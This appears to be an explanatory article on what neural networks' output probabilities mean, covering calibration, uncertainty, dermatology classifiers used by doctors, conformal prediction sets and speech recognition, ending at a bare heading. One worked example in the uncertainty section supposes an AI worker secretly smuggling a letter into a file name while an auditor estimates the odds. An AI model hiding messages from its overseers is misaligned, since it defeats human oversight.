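# What a neural model's output probabilities mean, and whether they can be explained to users

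## What the output distribution is and how it is judged

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which are learned from examples during training. Many networks choose among alternatives, such as which digit a scribble shows, which disease a photograph suggests, or which word comes next in a sentence. Such a network usually computes a probability for every alternative, and a further step, often just picking the most probable one, produces the answer the user sees. The probabilities add up to one, and together they form the network's output distribution, which most users never see.

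Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) argued in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that people have a natural feel for probabilities, so showing them a good confidence figure helps them decide when to trust a network whose decisions are otherwise hard to interpret. This argument holds only if the figure has a definite meaning. That meaning is easiest to work out for a network that reads handwritten digits, because the possible answers are few and fixed and nearly every image has one right answer.

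### From scores to probabilities

The digit network takes in the grey levels of a small image, passes them through layers of arithmetic, and ends with ten numbers, one for each digit from 0 to 9. These raw scores, or logits, can be negative or positive and of any size. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score for label $k$, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. Raising $e$ to the power of each score makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the terms add up to one.

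Suppose someone has written a 4 with the top nearly closed, so that it looks much like a 9. The network's scores are 4 for "4", 3 for "9" and 0.5 for "7", and the other seven digits score low enough to ignore. The exponentials of the three scores are about 54.6, 20.1 and 1.6. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of about 0.72, 0.26 and 0.02. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would leave them unchanged. A label that scores one point higher than another is always $e$ (about 2.7) times as probable.

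At temperature 2 the formula halves the scores first, and the same image gets probabilities of about 0.56, 0.34 and 0.10. The order of the labels stays the same, so the answer is still "4". Higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer to equal, while temperatures near zero put nearly all the probability on the top label. Judging whether 72% or 56% is the correct figure requires comparing the probabilities with outcomes, because nothing in the image or the network's layers settles it. To correct a network's probabilities, Guo and colleagues hold back some labelled images and pick the value of $T$ at which the probabilities best fit the labels.

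One further quantity describes how spread out a distribution is. Its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

measured in bits. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, about 3.3 bits for ten digits, when every label has the same share. The doubtful 4 has an entropy of 0.97 bits at temperature 1, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin, and 1.32 bits at temperature 2.

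### What training does to the numbers

The scores come from training on many thousands of images, each labeled with the digit it shows. For each image, the training program computes a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the label. With the probabilities above and natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.34 if the label is "4", 1.34 if it is "9" and 3.84 if it is "7". The program repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to lower the average penalty.

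Suppose a hundred scribbles are so alike that the network gives them all the same output, and seventy are labelled "4" and thirty "9". If the network gives "4" a probability of 0.9, it does well on the seventy and very badly on the thirty, and the average loss is 0.76. An even split gives 0.69, and the minimum is 0.61, at a probability of exactly 0.7. The training updates lead to the same value. An image labelled "4" pushes the score for "4" up in proportion to how far the probability of "4" falls short of 1, and an image labelled "9" pushes it down in proportion to the probability of "4". At 0.7, seventy upward pushes of 0.3 balance thirty downward pushes of 0.7, so the probability settles at the frequency of the label among the images that the network treats alike.

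The probability a model learns depends on how its training data were labelled. Say ten people read the same smudge and seven of them take it for a 4. If the data set keeps all ten readings, training pulls the probability towards 0.7. If it keeps only the majority reading, every smudge of that kind is labelled "4" and training pulls the probability towards 1. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that standard methods for correcting a network's probabilities assume a single label per input, and proposes aiming at the spread of the annotators' readings instead. So even for digits, 0.7 can reflect the handwriting or how a research team tidied its data.

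Averaged over the whole population of images, cross-entropy is lowest if and only if the network's distribution equals the true distribution of labels for every image. No actual network reaches that point, because it can represent only some functions and its training stops at an approximate minimum. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) showed that under such limits, minimizing cross-entropy can fail to give accurate probabilities. Their counterexample uses logistic regression, a very small model, with one input number and two labels. Half the examples have label 0 and inputs spread evenly from −3 to 1, and the other half have label 1 and inputs spread evenly from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1 the two labels are equally likely, and outside that range the label is certain. The true probability of label 1 therefore rises in steps, from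 0 to 1/2 to 1, but logistic regression can only produce a smooth S-shaped curve. The curve with the lowest cross-entropy gives probabilities that are far from the true frequencies.

Larger networks can do better because they meet a weaker condition. If a digit network's answers at 90% are right only 80% of the time, a simple correction that turns 0.9 into 0.8 would lower its loss. Błasiok and colleagues proved that a network's probabilities are close to the right frequencies when no smooth correction of this kind would lower the loss by much, and far from them when one would. A deep network can learn such a correction in its own layers, so thorough training should already have found it, though this last step is a plausible heuristic and not a theorem.

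Training lowers the loss on the training images, but the loss that matters here is the one on new images. With a small training set, the two diverge. Once the network classifies nearly every training image correctly, pushing its probabilities closer to 1 still lowers the training loss, even if it raises the loss on new images. Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of 2017 were overconfident. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that newer ones were much better calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current ones tend to be underconfident on familiar kinds of image.

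### Calibration and discrimination

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty from confidence, two terms that researchers often use interchangeably. Uncertainty is the spread of the model's predictions, and there is no true value to compare it with. Confidence concerns whether the answer is correct, which can be checked. For the digit network, confidence is usually the largest of the ten probabilities.

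Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Among all the images on which the network's confidence is 0.8, a calibrated network gets 80% right, and the same holds at every other level:

$$P(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

No finite test set contains enough images at exactly 0.8 to check this directly, so the usual measure, expected calibration error or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by confidence. For each bin it takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and then it averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

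$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images of digits, which are grouped into three bins by its confidence. In the first bin, 600 images have an average confidence of 0.95, and the network gets 93% of them right. In the second, 300 images average 0.75, and it gets 70% right. In the third, 100 images average 0.55, and it gets 60% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.05. Their average, weighted by the number of images in each bin, is 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points.

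ECE can miss errors in opposite directions because they can cancel inside a bin. The formula also uses the absolute size of each gap, so chance deviations in a finite sample do not cancel out, and even a perfectly calibrated network will usually show some error. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this effect on a related measure that looks for gaps within subgroups of the data. Given the exact true probabilities, which have no calibration error, that measure returned a positive error at every sample size tested.

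Calibration describes groups of answers, so it can't show whether any single probability is right. Real data can't show this either, because each image comes with a label rather than a probability. Dai and colleagues therefore built simulated worlds whose probabilities they could calculate. In one of them, a short memo describes a paper under peer review. Acceptance depends on the paper's qualities and on a random adjustment that the memo leaves out. Adding up the hidden possibilities gives the exact chance of acceptance, which is 86.0% for one memo. The acceptance rate across that whole world is 24.1%, so a model that gave 24.1% for every paper would be perfectly calibrated but 62 points too low on that memo.

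Such a model lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose the network gets three digits right, at confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and two wrong, at 0.70 and 0.50. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random confidences would score 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would score 1.

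A network can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. A digit network whose confidence is always 60%, and whose answers are right 60% of the time, has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. The 60% is accurate, but it doesn't help anyone decide which digits to check by eye. A second network is also right 60% of the time, but its confidence is 90% on every correct answer and 80% on every mistake. Its AUROC is 1 and its ECE is 0.38. A clerk could use its confidence to choose which readings to send to a colleague, but a bank that took 80% to be the chance of a correct reading would accept many misread cheques.

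### Doubt in the question and doubt in the model

The doubtful 4 in the running example may be so badly written, because the writer's pen slipped, that ten careful readers would disagree about which digit it is. The network might have trouble with a different image only because its training set had no 7s with a bar through the stem, which people in much of Europe write and read easily. More training images would resolve the second case but not the first.

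*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) uses two examples to explain the technical names for this distinction. Uncertainty about a fair coin toss is aleatoric because it comes from chance in the toss itself, and studying coins won't improve the odds of a correct guess beyond 50%. The Swahili word "kichwa" means either "head" or "tail", and someone who knows no Swahili may also consider the two equally likely. This uncertainty is epistemic because it comes from a lack of knowledge, which a dictionary would fix. The probabilities are 50/50 in both cases, so a single probability distribution can't show which kind of uncertainty it represents.

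Calibration does not show whether a model is uncertain because the input is ambiguous or because the model cannot tell clear cases apart. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that reads X-rays and predicts a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. Every scan given that probability may be ambiguous, or half may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell which are which. Either way, half the patients get a cast, so the 50% is calibrated. The data also look identical if each scan has only one label. A second, independent doctor's opinion on each scan would reveal the difference, because the two doctors would disagree half the time on ambiguous scans and never on clear ones.

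Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, trained networks on ordinary handwritten digits mixed with deliberately ambiguous ones. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes the ambiguous ones as blends of two digits made by a separate image-generating network. The entropy of the output distribution was low for clean digits and high for the blends, as it should be. Then they showed the networks pictures of clothing. A digit network has no label for a shirt, but its ten probabilities still have to add up to one, so it returned some distribution over digits. The entropy of that distribution was arbitrary. For the same picture, it could be low in one network, high in another and middling in a third, although all were trained on the same data.

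One common remedy is to train several networks and average their distributions. The entropy of the average is the sum of two parts. The first is the average entropy of the individual networks, which estimates the ambiguity in the image, and the second grows as the networks disagree. If two networks both split a digit 50/50 between "4" and "9", the average has 1 bit of entropy, all from ambiguity in the image. If one network is certain of "4" and the other of "9", the average also has 1 bit, but all from disagreement. The method can separate the two parts because it uses more than one output distribution, but it takes several times as much computing.

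The line between the two kinds of doubt depends on what information the model has. In another of the simulated worlds in *ProbabilityBench*, there are even odds that an AI worker has smuggled a secret letter into a 16-letter file name. An auditor who knows the secret letter, and finds it in the position where it would be hidden, can put the probability of smuggling at 26/27, or 96%. The remaining 4% is the chance that the letter is there by coincidence. If the auditor knows only that the secret is one of eight letters, and finds one of the eight in that position, the probability drops to 26/34, or 76%. More training could not improve on 76% from that evidence, but telling the auditor the secret letter would.

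### From ten labels to a whole vocabulary

Like the digit network, a language model ends with logits and a softmax, but its labels are tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its vocabulary contains many thousands of them. The model converts each token in the text so far into a list of numbers, and each layer adds to those lists. The model then uses the last token's list to compute one logit for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into a distribution over the next token. A separate procedure picks a token and adds it to the text, and the computation repeats.

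The picking can be automatic, always taking the most probable token, or it can be a random draw weighted by the probabilities, with the temperature controlling how adventurous the draw is. Random draws are why the same question can get different answers from the same model on the same day. The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the ones before it:

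$$p(\text{text}) = p(\text{token}_1)\times p(\text{token}_2 \mid \text{token}_1)\times p(\text{token}_3 \mid \text{token}_1,\text{token}_2)\times\cdots$$

The product of token probabilities shrinks quickly as a text gets longer. A sentence of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.12. Different wordings of the same answer also split the probability between them. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". These answers have the same meaning, but each has its own probability. A token probability can also refer to different things depending on the token's role in the sentence, whereas a digit network's 0.72 for "4" refers to the digit.

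The two sources of doubt are also hard to separate in language. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested whether various measures could pick out the ambiguous questions in a collection. An example is what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word. "Anagram" and "dyslexia" are both good answers, so a spread of answers need not mean ignorance. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model from Meta, measures computed from the model's outputs reached an AUROC of only 0.54 or 0.55, barely above chance. A simple classifier using the model's internal numbers reached 0.71 to 0.73, which suggests that the network contains some information about ambiguity that its outputs do not show. This advantage nearly disappeared on two other sets of questions, so the internal numbers do not reliably detect ambiguity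 either. Liang and colleagues count the token distribution as only one of four places to look for uncertainty, along with the contributions of individual components, the internal state they add up to, and the meanings of finished answers.

Language models are trained in two broad stages. The first produces a base model, which only predicts text. It is trained on passages from a huge collection of writing, with a cross-entropy penalty on each next token. By the same argument as for the hundred scribbles, its probabilities move towards the frequency with which each token follows text of that kind. Nakkiran and colleagues note that on multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is a single letter, a base model's probabilities for A, B, C and D are often calibrated. In longer texts, errors accumulate because the model continues its own writing, whereas in training every prediction follows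 real writing. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which the entropy at each step was about right at first, then rose as the text grew longer.

The second stage, post-training, adapts the base model to follow instructions, please the people who rate its answers, or solve set tasks. Much of it uses reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers instead of penalising each token for its distance from real text. The pressure for probabilities to match frequencies then weakens or disappears. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The base model is well calibrated, and the paper uses the later version as an example of how post-trained models may depart from calibration. Almost every chatbot the public uses has been post-trained.

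### Three questions for any output distribution

The digit network's output probabilities refer to the share of each recorded label among images that the network treats alike. For a base model, they refer to the share of each next token in similar writing, which may be unrelated to whether a sentence is true.

Calibration and discrimination are measures of how well the output probabilities match how often the system is right, and only a test against known answers can establish either.

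The output probabilities do not explain how the system reached its answer. The 0.72 for "4" is the result of the computation and does not show the steps that led to it. One network might arrive at 0.72 from the small gap at the top of the digit, and another from a speck that a particular scanner leaves on its images. Both networks could be perfectly calibrated on images from that scanner.

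## A skin-lesion classifier and the doctors who read its probabilities

Like the digit network, a skin-lesion classifier ends in a softmax over a fixed list of labels, but the doctors who read its probabilities already know every label. Dermatologists examine suspicious spots through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light. One widely used public collection of dermatoscope photographs has seven diagnostic classes. Melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, and a combined class of actinic keratoses (sun-damage patches) and early surface carcinomas count as malignant. Moles, benign keratoses, dermatofibromas (small firm nodules) and vascular lesions count as benign. A doctor who reads "melanoma 62%, mole 30%" knows what both lesions look like and what to do about each.

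### What the percentages refer to

The 62% is an estimate of how often lesions that look like this one are recorded as melanoma. In *Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) trained a network on the public collection and tested it on a benchmark of 1,511 further images. The recorded diagnosis usually rests on better evidence than a photograph. For 786 of the test images it came from a pathologist's report, for 458 from more than a year and a half of follow-up in which the lesion didn't change, and for nearly all the rest from agreement among experts on straightforward cases. The benchmark leaves out lesions with ambiguous pathology reports, so it can't test the probabilities on lesions that pathologists themselves are unsure about.

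The percentages also depend on how common each diagnosis was in training. Moles far outnumber melanomas, so developers often make the rare classes count for more. Tschandl and colleagues did this by weighting the loss. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, used a weighted sampler to adapt PanDerm, a larger model that had first learned from more than two million skin images. Weighting helps a network learn the rare classes, but it shifts the probabilities away from the frequencies a clinic would see. If each diagnosis looks the same in both places, the correction is

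$$p_{\text{clinic}}(k) = \frac{p(k)\,r_k}{\sum_j p(j)\,r_j}$$

where $r_k$ is how common diagnosis $k$ is in the clinic, divided by how common the weighting made it in training.

Suppose the weighting makes all seven diagnoses count equally, and the network gives a lesion equal probabilities of being a melanoma or a mole, 50% each. A doctor who takes the 50% at face value is assuming that melanomas and moles are equally common, which is not true in any clinic. The images that raters saw in the 2020 study came from a pool with 809 moles and 171 melanomas, so the right probability of melanoma for such a lesion in that pool is 171/980, or 17%. In a practice that sees fifty moles for every melanoma, it is 2%.

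### What the runners-up add

Most software would show only the top diagnosis, but the other probabilities also hold information. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained small networks to copy all the output probabilities of a large one, known as soft labels, instead of only the right answers. For a picture of a BMW, a network might give "garbage truck" a tiny probability that is still many times larger than the one for "carrot", and such ratios reflect which things look alike. In one experiment, they removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they adjusted one parameter, the network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits.

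In medicine, the second most likely diagnosis can change what a doctor should do. Suppose a classifier gives each of two lesions a 70% probability of being a mole, and the next 28% goes to melanoma for the first and benign keratosis for the second. A display showing only the top label and its probability would be identical for both patients, even though only the first has more than a one-in-four chance of a potentially fatal cancer.

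### Doctors who saw the probabilities

Yan and colleagues tested PanDerm with 41 clinicians on an online training platform run by the Medical University of Vienna. The clinicians worked through batches of ten photographs. For each photograph they chose one of the seven diagnoses, saw PanDerm's probabilities for all seven as bars and numbers, and then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.80 overall, and from 0.69 to 0.83 on melanomas. Grouped by skill on introductory exercises, the 11 least skilled clinicians gained 17 percentage points, the 21 in the middle gained 12, and the 9 most skilled gained 6.

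PanDerm alone scored 0.81, so a clinician who ignored the probabilities and copied the name beside the longest bar would have done as well as the assisted group. No group saw only the name, so the study can't separate the effect of the probabilities from the effect of being given an answer. The larger gains among less skilled clinicians are also consistent with copying, because they started further below the model and had more to gain from it. Everyone first answered unaided, so a second look at the same photograph may also have helped a little. The study shows that the display improves diagnosis on this benchmark, but it doesn't show that clinicians understood the percentages.

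Tschandl and colleagues had compared several displays on the same platform five years earlier. Their 302 raters came from 41 countries, and more than half were board-certified dermatologists. Each rater diagnosed batches of 28 images, four from each class, first unaided and then with one of four kinds of help:

- the network's seven probabilities
- a single probability that the lesion was malignant
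- similar images from the collection with their known diagnoses
- the percentages of earlier human raters who had chosen each diagnosis

Raters' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the seven probabilities. The malignancy score and the similar images did not improve accuracy. Raters spent an average of 16.5 seconds with the similar images, compared with 4.6 seconds with the probabilities, and looked at fewer of the images as the test went on.

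The task in this comparison favoured the full distribution, because it was to name one of seven diagnoses and a malignancy score doesn't identify any of them. Percentages from earlier human raters also helped, so the benefit isn't specific to a network's output. A single score may be the right display for deciding whether to cut a lesion out. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study called PROVE-AI, which applied a melanoma score to 603 lesions, 95 of them melanomas. The researchers had set the threshold in advance to catch 95% of melanomas. It caught 96.8% but cleared only 37.4% of the other lesions, so about 410 lesions were flagged, and roughly 22% of those were melanomas. The dermatologists still became better at telling melanomas from other lesions after seeing the score.

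How doctors changed their minds is better evidence that they use the numbers. When raters in the 2020 study disagreed with the network's top diagnosis, they were more likely to switch to it if its probability was much higher than that of their own choice. Those who kept their own diagnosis had usually picked one that the network ranked second or third. Both patterns suggest that raters looked at more than the first bar. But the patterns could also arise if raters ignored the bars, because a lesion that the network nearly classifies as a mole probably looks like a mole to the doctor as well.

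*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (Maron, Utikal and colleagues, 2020) reports data on whether doctors used a network's confidence to tell good advice from bad. Twelve dermatologists each judged 100 images as melanoma or mole, first alone and later with the network's answer and its confidence. That confidence averaged 65.4% when only the network was right and 32.9% when only the dermatologist was right, so it was a strong clue to when to accept the network's answer. Yet dermatologists switched to the network's answer in 39% of the cases where only they had been right, not much less than the 46% where only the network was right. Both rates are imprecise with twelve participants, but they suggest that the dermatologists made little use of the confidence figure.

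The scale of that figure may have been part of the problem. With two labels, the winning probability is always at least 50%, and Maron and colleagues remapped it to run from 0% to 100%. The displayed confidence averaged 65.0%, which corresponds to a probability of 82.5% if they stretched the range evenly. The network was right 81.9% of the time, so the original probabilities would have matched its accuracy closely on average, but the displayed numbers looked far too low.

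| Study | What doctors saw | Doctors alone | Doctors with display | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tschandl and colleagues | Seven probabilities | 63.6% | 77.0% | 77.7% |
| Maron and colleagues | One of two labels, with confidence | 65.0% | 73.6% | 81.9% |
| Yan and colleagues | Seven probabilities | 69% | 80% | 81% |

The first model figure is the network's average success rate across the seven classes, which is the fair comparison for batches with equal numbers of each. Assisted doctors did not beat the model in any of the three studies. They should have beaten it if they had reliably known when to trust it and when to trust themselves. Experts in the 2020 study showed signs of this skill, since they gained from the display only when they were unsure of their first diagnosis.

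### Overconfidence and its repair

If a wide gap between the bars leads doctors to switch, they will switch too often when the network exaggerates the gap. Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of 2017 were overconfident, and compared several ways of correcting them after training. The simplest, temperature scaling, fits a single temperature and did about as well as more elaborate methods, or better. On a 110-layer network that sorted pictures into 100 categories, it cut the expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

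Suppose a lesion classifier gives 90% to melanoma, 8% to mole and 2% to benign keratosis, and the fitted temperature is 2. The corrected probabilities are 69%, 21% and 10%. Melanoma still ranks first, but its lead over mole shrinks from 82 points to 48. A doctor who thinks the lesion is a mole would probably keep that diagnosis more often after seeing the corrected probabilities, although both sets come from the same scores. The correction also makes the smaller probabilities large enough to notice. Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature for the same reason, since at the normal setting the small probabilities were informative but too close to zero to have much effect on the small network's training.

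Some newer classifiers are instead underconfident and need a temperature below 1. A single temperature also can't fix errors that differ between diagnoses. If a network is overconfident about melanomas and underconfident about moles, any change in temperature that helps one makes the other worse.

### Lesions, patients and cameras outside the training data

Changing the temperature can't help when the network has no label for a lesion. In another part of their study, Tschandl and colleagues asked dermatologists to reconsider 79 lesions that surgeons had removed. One was a scar and one was a squamous cell carcinoma, and the network had a label for neither. As with the digit network shown pictures of clothing, the probabilities still had to add up to 100% across the labels it had.

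Part of the reason is that softmax uses only the differences between scores. Suppose a typical melanoma scores 9 for "melanoma" and 6 for "mole", a scar scores 1 and −2, and all other labels score far lower for both images. Both images get about 95% for melanoma and 5% for mole. The scar's low scores may have been a sign that it resembles nothing in the training data, but converting them to percentages removes that sign.

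A classifier can also do worse on familiar diagnoses when the photographs come from a different source. Tschandl and colleagues ran their network on pictures that 93 people at high risk of skin cancer had taken of their own lesions for an earlier trial. It gave the right diagnosis for 53.9% of the pictures, compared with 76.2% on the benchmark. Pham and colleagues report a similar drop in a 2019 international challenge. The best algorithm's accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 82.0% on familiar kinds of image and 58.8% on a set meant to reflect the variety of real clinics, where diagnoses missing from the training data were especially hard. They also cite work that found lower performance on darker skin. These figures measure accuracy rather than calibration, but probabilities that were well calibrated before such a drop stay so only if they fall by the same amount.

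Doctors do not reliably catch the resulting errors. To imitate a faulty network, Tschandl and colleagues took images that the network had diagnosed correctly and swapped the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis came first. Among 155 raters, the median change in accuracy was a gain of 9.5% with the unaltered probabilities and a loss of 6.3% with the altered ones. Raters at every level of experience, including those with more than ten years of practice, did worse with the false display than without it.

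One remedy is to withhold doubtful predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which 259 clinicians made treatment decisions with no AI, with every AI prediction, or with potentially harmful predictions withheld. The experimenters used the true diagnoses, with some deliberate errors, to choose which predictions to withhold. Withholding reduced the harm from wrong predictions overall, but clinicians then missed more cases that needed treatment. A real system would have to identify doubtful predictions without knowing the true diagnoses.

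### Lists of diagnoses instead of percentages

A different kind of display drops the percentages and shows a list of possible diagnoses, which is short when the network is sure and long when it is not. Conformal prediction is a method for building such lists so that they contain the right answer at a rate chosen beforehand. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the standard procedure. For a target of 90%, it could go like this:

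1. Hold back 19 lesions with known diagnoses that the network did not train on.
2. For each one, subtract from 1 the probability that the network gave to the true diagnosis. The result is near 0 if the network did well and near 1 if it did badly.
3. Put the 19 results in order and take the 18th smallest as the threshold. The 18 comes from multiplying 19 + 1 by 0.9. Suppose the threshold is 0.85.
4. For a new lesion, list every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85, or 15%.

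If the classifier assigns a lesion probabilities of 55% for melanoma, 30% for mole and 10% for benign keratosis, the lesion gets the list "melanoma, mole", while a lesion with a 97% probability for mole gets only "mole".

The target rate follows from a counting argument. If the new lesion comes from the same source as the 19, the result for its true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the results are put in order. In 18 of those places it is no higher than the threshold, so the list contains the true diagnosis with probability 18/20. This argument doesn't require the network's probabilities to be calibrated, though a network with poor probabilities will produce longer lists.

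The guarantee is an average over all lesions, so it can hold even when the lists miss most melanomas. Suppose a clinic sees 90 moles and 10 melanomas, and its lists include the correct diagnosis for 88 of the moles and 2 of the melanomas. The overall rate is 90%, but eight melanomas are missing from their lists. The guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets that could have been collected, so the rate with any one set may be lower. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that a guarantee which holds for any number of calibration cases may tempt inexperienced clinicians to use too few. With 19 lesions, about one calibration set in twelve produces lists that include the correct diagnosis less than 80% of the time. With 1,000, the rate nearly always stays within about two percentage points of 90%.

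Strict targets for dangerous errors need even more data. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) presents a method that builds lists and recommended actions around severe errors, then tests whether the data support the claimed limit. On skin images it could certify an overall limit of 5% but not 1%, because there were too few severe cases to support the stricter limit even if the method had made no errors. Ruling out an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 cases with no errors, and more if several claims are tested at once.

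Cresswell and colleagues tested whether such lists help people decide. They paid 450 members of the public to identify objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, the emotion in online comments, or the type of a name in a sentence. Some had no help, some always saw the model's top three answers, and some saw conformal lists. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that both contained the right answer about equally often. Conformal lists led to higher accuracy on all three tasks. On the emotion task, people got 59.1% right with them and 55.4% with the fixed lists. People benefited most when the list had one entry. However, the model alone scored 67.2% on the emotion task, and it was more accurate than the people using its lists on two of the three tasks.

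Unlike that experiment, *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) showed some participants the percentages. The researchers divided 600 people among four displays: no prediction, the top answer with its probability, the top ten with theirs, or a conformal list. Each person chose among 1,000 labels for 16 images, some of which the researchers had spoiled with blur, snow or frost. On easy spoiled images, people were right 89.6% of the time with the single answer, 85.7% with the top ten and 79.5% with the conformal list. On hard spoiled images, people did best with the conformal lists, even though these averaged between 30 and 91 labels. On hard unspoiled images, people were right 74.2% of the time with the shorter conformal lists and 52.8% with the longer ones.

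There is also no single best way to use a list, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out. With calibrated probabilities, a doctor can weigh the chance of melanoma against the harm of a needless operation, but the list "melanoma, mole" is the same whether melanoma has a probability of 80% or 16%. One option is to make people choose from the list. In an experiment with 2,751 participants, *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) found that people who had to do this named everyday objects more accurately than those who could also answer "other". Such a rule would be risky in a skin clinic, where the right diagnosis may not be among the classifier's labels.

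All three experiments used members of the public and everyday material, so their results may not carry over to dermatologists. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal lists for images of cervical cells with the sets of labels several experts had given, but did not test how readers used the lists. The lists reliably included the true class but often added classes the experts thought unlikely, which is one reason for caution.

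### Whether the probabilities explain the diagnosis

A doctor who sees 60% for actinic keratosis and 30% for benign keratosis learns which two diagnoses to weigh against each other. This resembles the differential diagnosis that doctors write for each other, and it can prompt the doctor to look again for features that distinguish the two. But the doctor has to know what those features are, because the percentages don't show which parts of the photograph favoured either diagnosis.

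Tschandl and colleagues found that their network was better than people at recognising pigmented actinic keratoses, but its probabilities did not show why. They used heat maps, which estimate how much each region of an image contributed to a prediction. In these maps, the skin around the lesion contributed more to predictions of actinic keratosis than to other diagnoses. Long exposure to the sun causes these lesions and damages the skin nearby, so the surrounding skin is a legitimate clue, which doctors who concentrate on the lesion tend to miss. After the researchers taught 189 medical students to look for sun damage around the lesion, the students' accuracy on actinic keratoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

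The same percentages can depend on irrelevant details in a photograph. Wei, Tada and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and skin cancer*, note that surgeons' ink marks and scale bars can affect a classifier's predictions, although people easily ignore them. If a network has learned that doctors draw on the skin around suspicious lesions, a pen mark might raise the probability of melanoma from 40% to 80%. Users could not tell this from the percentage, just as they could not tell from the digit network's 0.72 that there was a speck on the scanner. The experiment with swapped probabilities also suggests that a percentage alone is not enough, since raters could have checked an account of the evidence against the photograph.

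Heat maps can expose a network's reliance on ink or background, but Pham and colleagues caution that they do not prove the network reached its answer for a medically valid reason. Pham and colleagues cite a review of 37 studies that applied explanation methods to skin-cancer images. Only three of those studies measured how the explanations affected people's performance or confidence.

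## A speech recogniser that marks doubtful words

A speech recogniser turns a recording into text, and many services also return a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each word. An app can use the scores to underline doubtful words. The lesion classifier has only seven possible diagnoses, whereas a recording has far too many possible transcripts to list. There is still nearly always one right answer, which is what the speaker said.

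### Sound and expectation

Some phrases sound almost alike. Renals and Hain (2013), in *Speech Recognition*, give the example of a question about whether a new display will "recognize speech", which a listener could also hear as one about a nudist play that will "wreck a nice beach". Older recognisers handled such pairs with two separate components. An acoustic model estimated how well each phrase fitted the sound, and a language model estimated how common the phrase was. Bayes' rule, which Dyer, in *CS 540 Lecture Notes*, presents as the basic approach to the problem, combines the two:

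$$P(\text{words} \mid \text{sound}) = \frac{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{words})\; P(\text{words})}{P(\text{sound})}$$

Suppose "wreck a nice beach" has a fit to the sound of 0.6 and a prior probability of 0.1, while "recognise speech" has a fit of 0.4 and a prior of 0.9. Multiplying fit by prior gives 0.06 for the first phrase and 0.36 for the second. If there are no other candidates, dividing each by their total, 0.42, gives probabilities of about 0.14 and 0.86. The recogniser writes "recognise speech", even though "wreck a nice beach" fits the sound better.

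That choice is sensible if the prior suits the conversation. At a meeting about storm damage on the coast, the two phrases might be equally common, and the same sound would then give "wreck a nice beach" a probability of 0.6.

### One probability for both

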